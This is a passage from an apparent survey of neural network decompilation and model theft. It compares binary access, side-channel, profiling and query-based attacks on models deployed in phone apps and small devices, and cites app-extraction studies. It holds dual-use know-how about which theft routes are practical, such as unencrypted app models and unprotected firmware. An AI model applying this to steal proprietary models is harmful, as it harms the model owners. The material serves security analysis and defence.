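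Decompilation is a small but growing field that surveys have largely overlooked. The wider problem of protecting models on devices has received more attention. About half of the defence papers covered in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* address theft of intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. Researchers seem to have put more work into protecting on-device models than into studying how much a compiled program reveals.

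### The case for binary access

When a company ships a model to its customers, an attacker can get it by becoming a customer. Huang, Zheng and colleagues therefore consider model-level access often more practical than control over inputs. An attacker can install an app on their own phone and study its model there, but doesn't normally control what another user's camera sees.

This reverses the usual ranking in research on cloud services, where sending inputs is the easiest thing an attacker can do. The two rankings concern different goals. A customer trying to copy a model can send it their own pictures, but a burglar has to change the input to someone else's lock in order to fool it.

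The same distinction applies to running the program. Huang, Zheng and colleagues consider execution-level attacks practical on the attacker's own device, but think they require a much stronger assumption when the target is another user's device. By this standard, BTD, NeuroScope and NeuroDeX are practical if the attacker can run the program on a machine they control.

Binary access also avoids some difficulties of side-channel attacks. Nayan and colleagues question whether such attacks would work in practice, because many attackers have to run software alongside the victim's or share memory with it. These attackers also have to store their recordings or keep sending them elsewhere, which makes discovery more likely. Someone analysing a program at home does not face these risks and needs no probe or laboratory.

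The maker also doesn't see the attacker's queries. Nayan and colleagues object that even 10,000 queries would noticeably increase a small device's power consumption, so a defender might detect and stop them. Such detection could protect a device in someone else's house, but not one the attacker has bought.

Finally, the program must contain or be able to load everything it needs to run the network. Liu and colleagues contrast this with side-channel attacks, most of which recover only the architecture. Their argument holds for a complete, unencrypted program but is weaker if the maker delivers the weights separately or keeps part of the network in trusted hardware.

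Some practical evidence supports these arguments. Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android app packages dating from 2020 onwards and extracted 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. They then tried five published attacks on these real models:

- ModelXRay, which searches app packages, found that 48.8 per cent of all the models, and 33.8 per cent of the distinct ones, were unencrypted.
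- ModelXtractor, which copies models from memory, produced no complete and usable model from ten encrypted ones.
- DeepSniffer, a side-channel attack, failed because of incompatible log files.
- DeepSteal, the Rowhammer attack, could not run the models because its code supported only four outdated types of hardware.
- ML-Doctor, which trains a copy on a model's answers, could not load any of the eight models in the right format.

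The only attack that worked needed just the app's files. This is good evidence that access to shipped files is realistic, but weaker evidence against the other methods, because most of the failures came from old or incompatible software. The result also doesn't show that an attacker would need a decompiler, since ModelXRay looks for ordinary model files.

### Why not simply query the program?

Anyone who can run a program can train a copy on its outputs without reading any code. Liu and colleagues give four reasons why decompiling it may be better.

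One problem is that an attacker may not know what the program does, and therefore what inputs to send it. This matters for an unlabelled file, but much less for a product such as a face-recognition door lock, whose buyer knows that its network processes faces.

Suitable inputs may also be hard to collect, for example if the owner trained the network on private medical images. This is their strongest objection, because even the attacks that used few queries relied on many relevant images, whereas BTD accepts any input in the right format.

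Their third point is that training a copy can be expensive and require powerful hardware. This objection is weak for small image classifiers, which can be cheap to copy. It matters more for large language models, but researchers have hardly tested decompilers on those.

Liu and colleagues also state that query-based methods generally need to know the architecture in advance. That was too broad when they wrote it, because the copies in *Knockoff Nets* worked even when their architecture differed from the victim's. The claim was more accurate for cryptanalytic attacks, which try to recover the actual function, until Shen and colleagues removed the requirement for some small networks in 2026.

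### The case against

Anwar and colleagues consider binary access a stronger assumption than their own. In their view, it typically requires access to the file system, expertise in reverse engineering, or the ability to monitor the running program. Their attack, InferNet, needs only summary data from a GPU profiler.

Which assumption is stronger depends on whose machine the network runs on. On a shared server, a customer may be able to see profiling data but not another customer's files, so InferNet's assumption can be more realistic. With a phone app, the attacker already has the files, and profiling someone else's phone would usually be harder.

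Their point about expertise is stronger. DnD and BTD automate most of the work for the programs they support, but someone had to read decompiled code to correct some of NeuroDeX's errors.

Anwar and colleagues also argue that attackers have less need to steal weights now that many developers adapt public models, but the owner's private changes are often what makes the product valuable.

Attackers also often don't need a decompiler, as the app studies showed, and Liu and colleagues concede that companies deploy many networks through frameworks such as TensorFlow. This makes binary access less important as a separate research problem on phones, but it makes theft easier.

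The most expensive models usually stay on their owners' servers, so even a perfect decompiler would not help a customer recover them. This argument is weaker for smaller models that must work offline, such as a face recogniser in a lock.

A recovered model may also be hard to use, like the one in the traffic-light app that Deng and colleagues described. Nayan and colleagues think an attacker is most likely to succeed with a model that does a common task, such as recognising bank cards, and runs on a popular framework. Huang, Zheng and colleagues similarly distinguish between reaching a model and recovering a complete, reusable one, because custom encryption or unusual software can prevent the recovery.

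This problem is smaller for an attacker who has the whole product. The door lock's software contains the network, the code that crops the picture, and the code that compares faces. An attacker who has only the network's code library, as LibSteal assumes, would have to reconstruct the cropping and comparison code.

### How realistic it is for each kind of product

| Where the network runs | Can an outsider get the program? | Would they need a neural network decompiler? |
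|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Yes, from an app store | Usually not, because most known models are separate files |
| Small device with unprotected software | Yes, from an update or a purchased unit | Yes, if the maker compiled the network ahead of time |
| Small device with encrypted software and a closed debugging port | Only after finding a key or attacking the hardware | Possibly, after that |
| Device that relies on a specialised accelerator | Sometimes | Yes, for compiled accelerator code, but no published tool can recover the network from it |
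| The owner's server | Not without a break-in or an insider | Probably not, because the weights are usually in files |

Decompilers thus matter most for small devices, but there is little evidence about such devices. Liu and colleagues report that makers of low-power chips and small devices have adopted neural network compilers. That doesn't show how many finished products contain a compiled network, or how many leave it unencrypted.

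Their most specific examples come from large companies. Amazon compiles networks for Intel processors, and Facebook has used Glow for the same purpose. This shows that compilation is commercially important, but outsiders can't download the programs if they stay on the companies' own servers. To find out how common compiled networks are on small devices, someone would have to collect software updates from many products, as researchers did with phone apps, and count the compiled networks in them.
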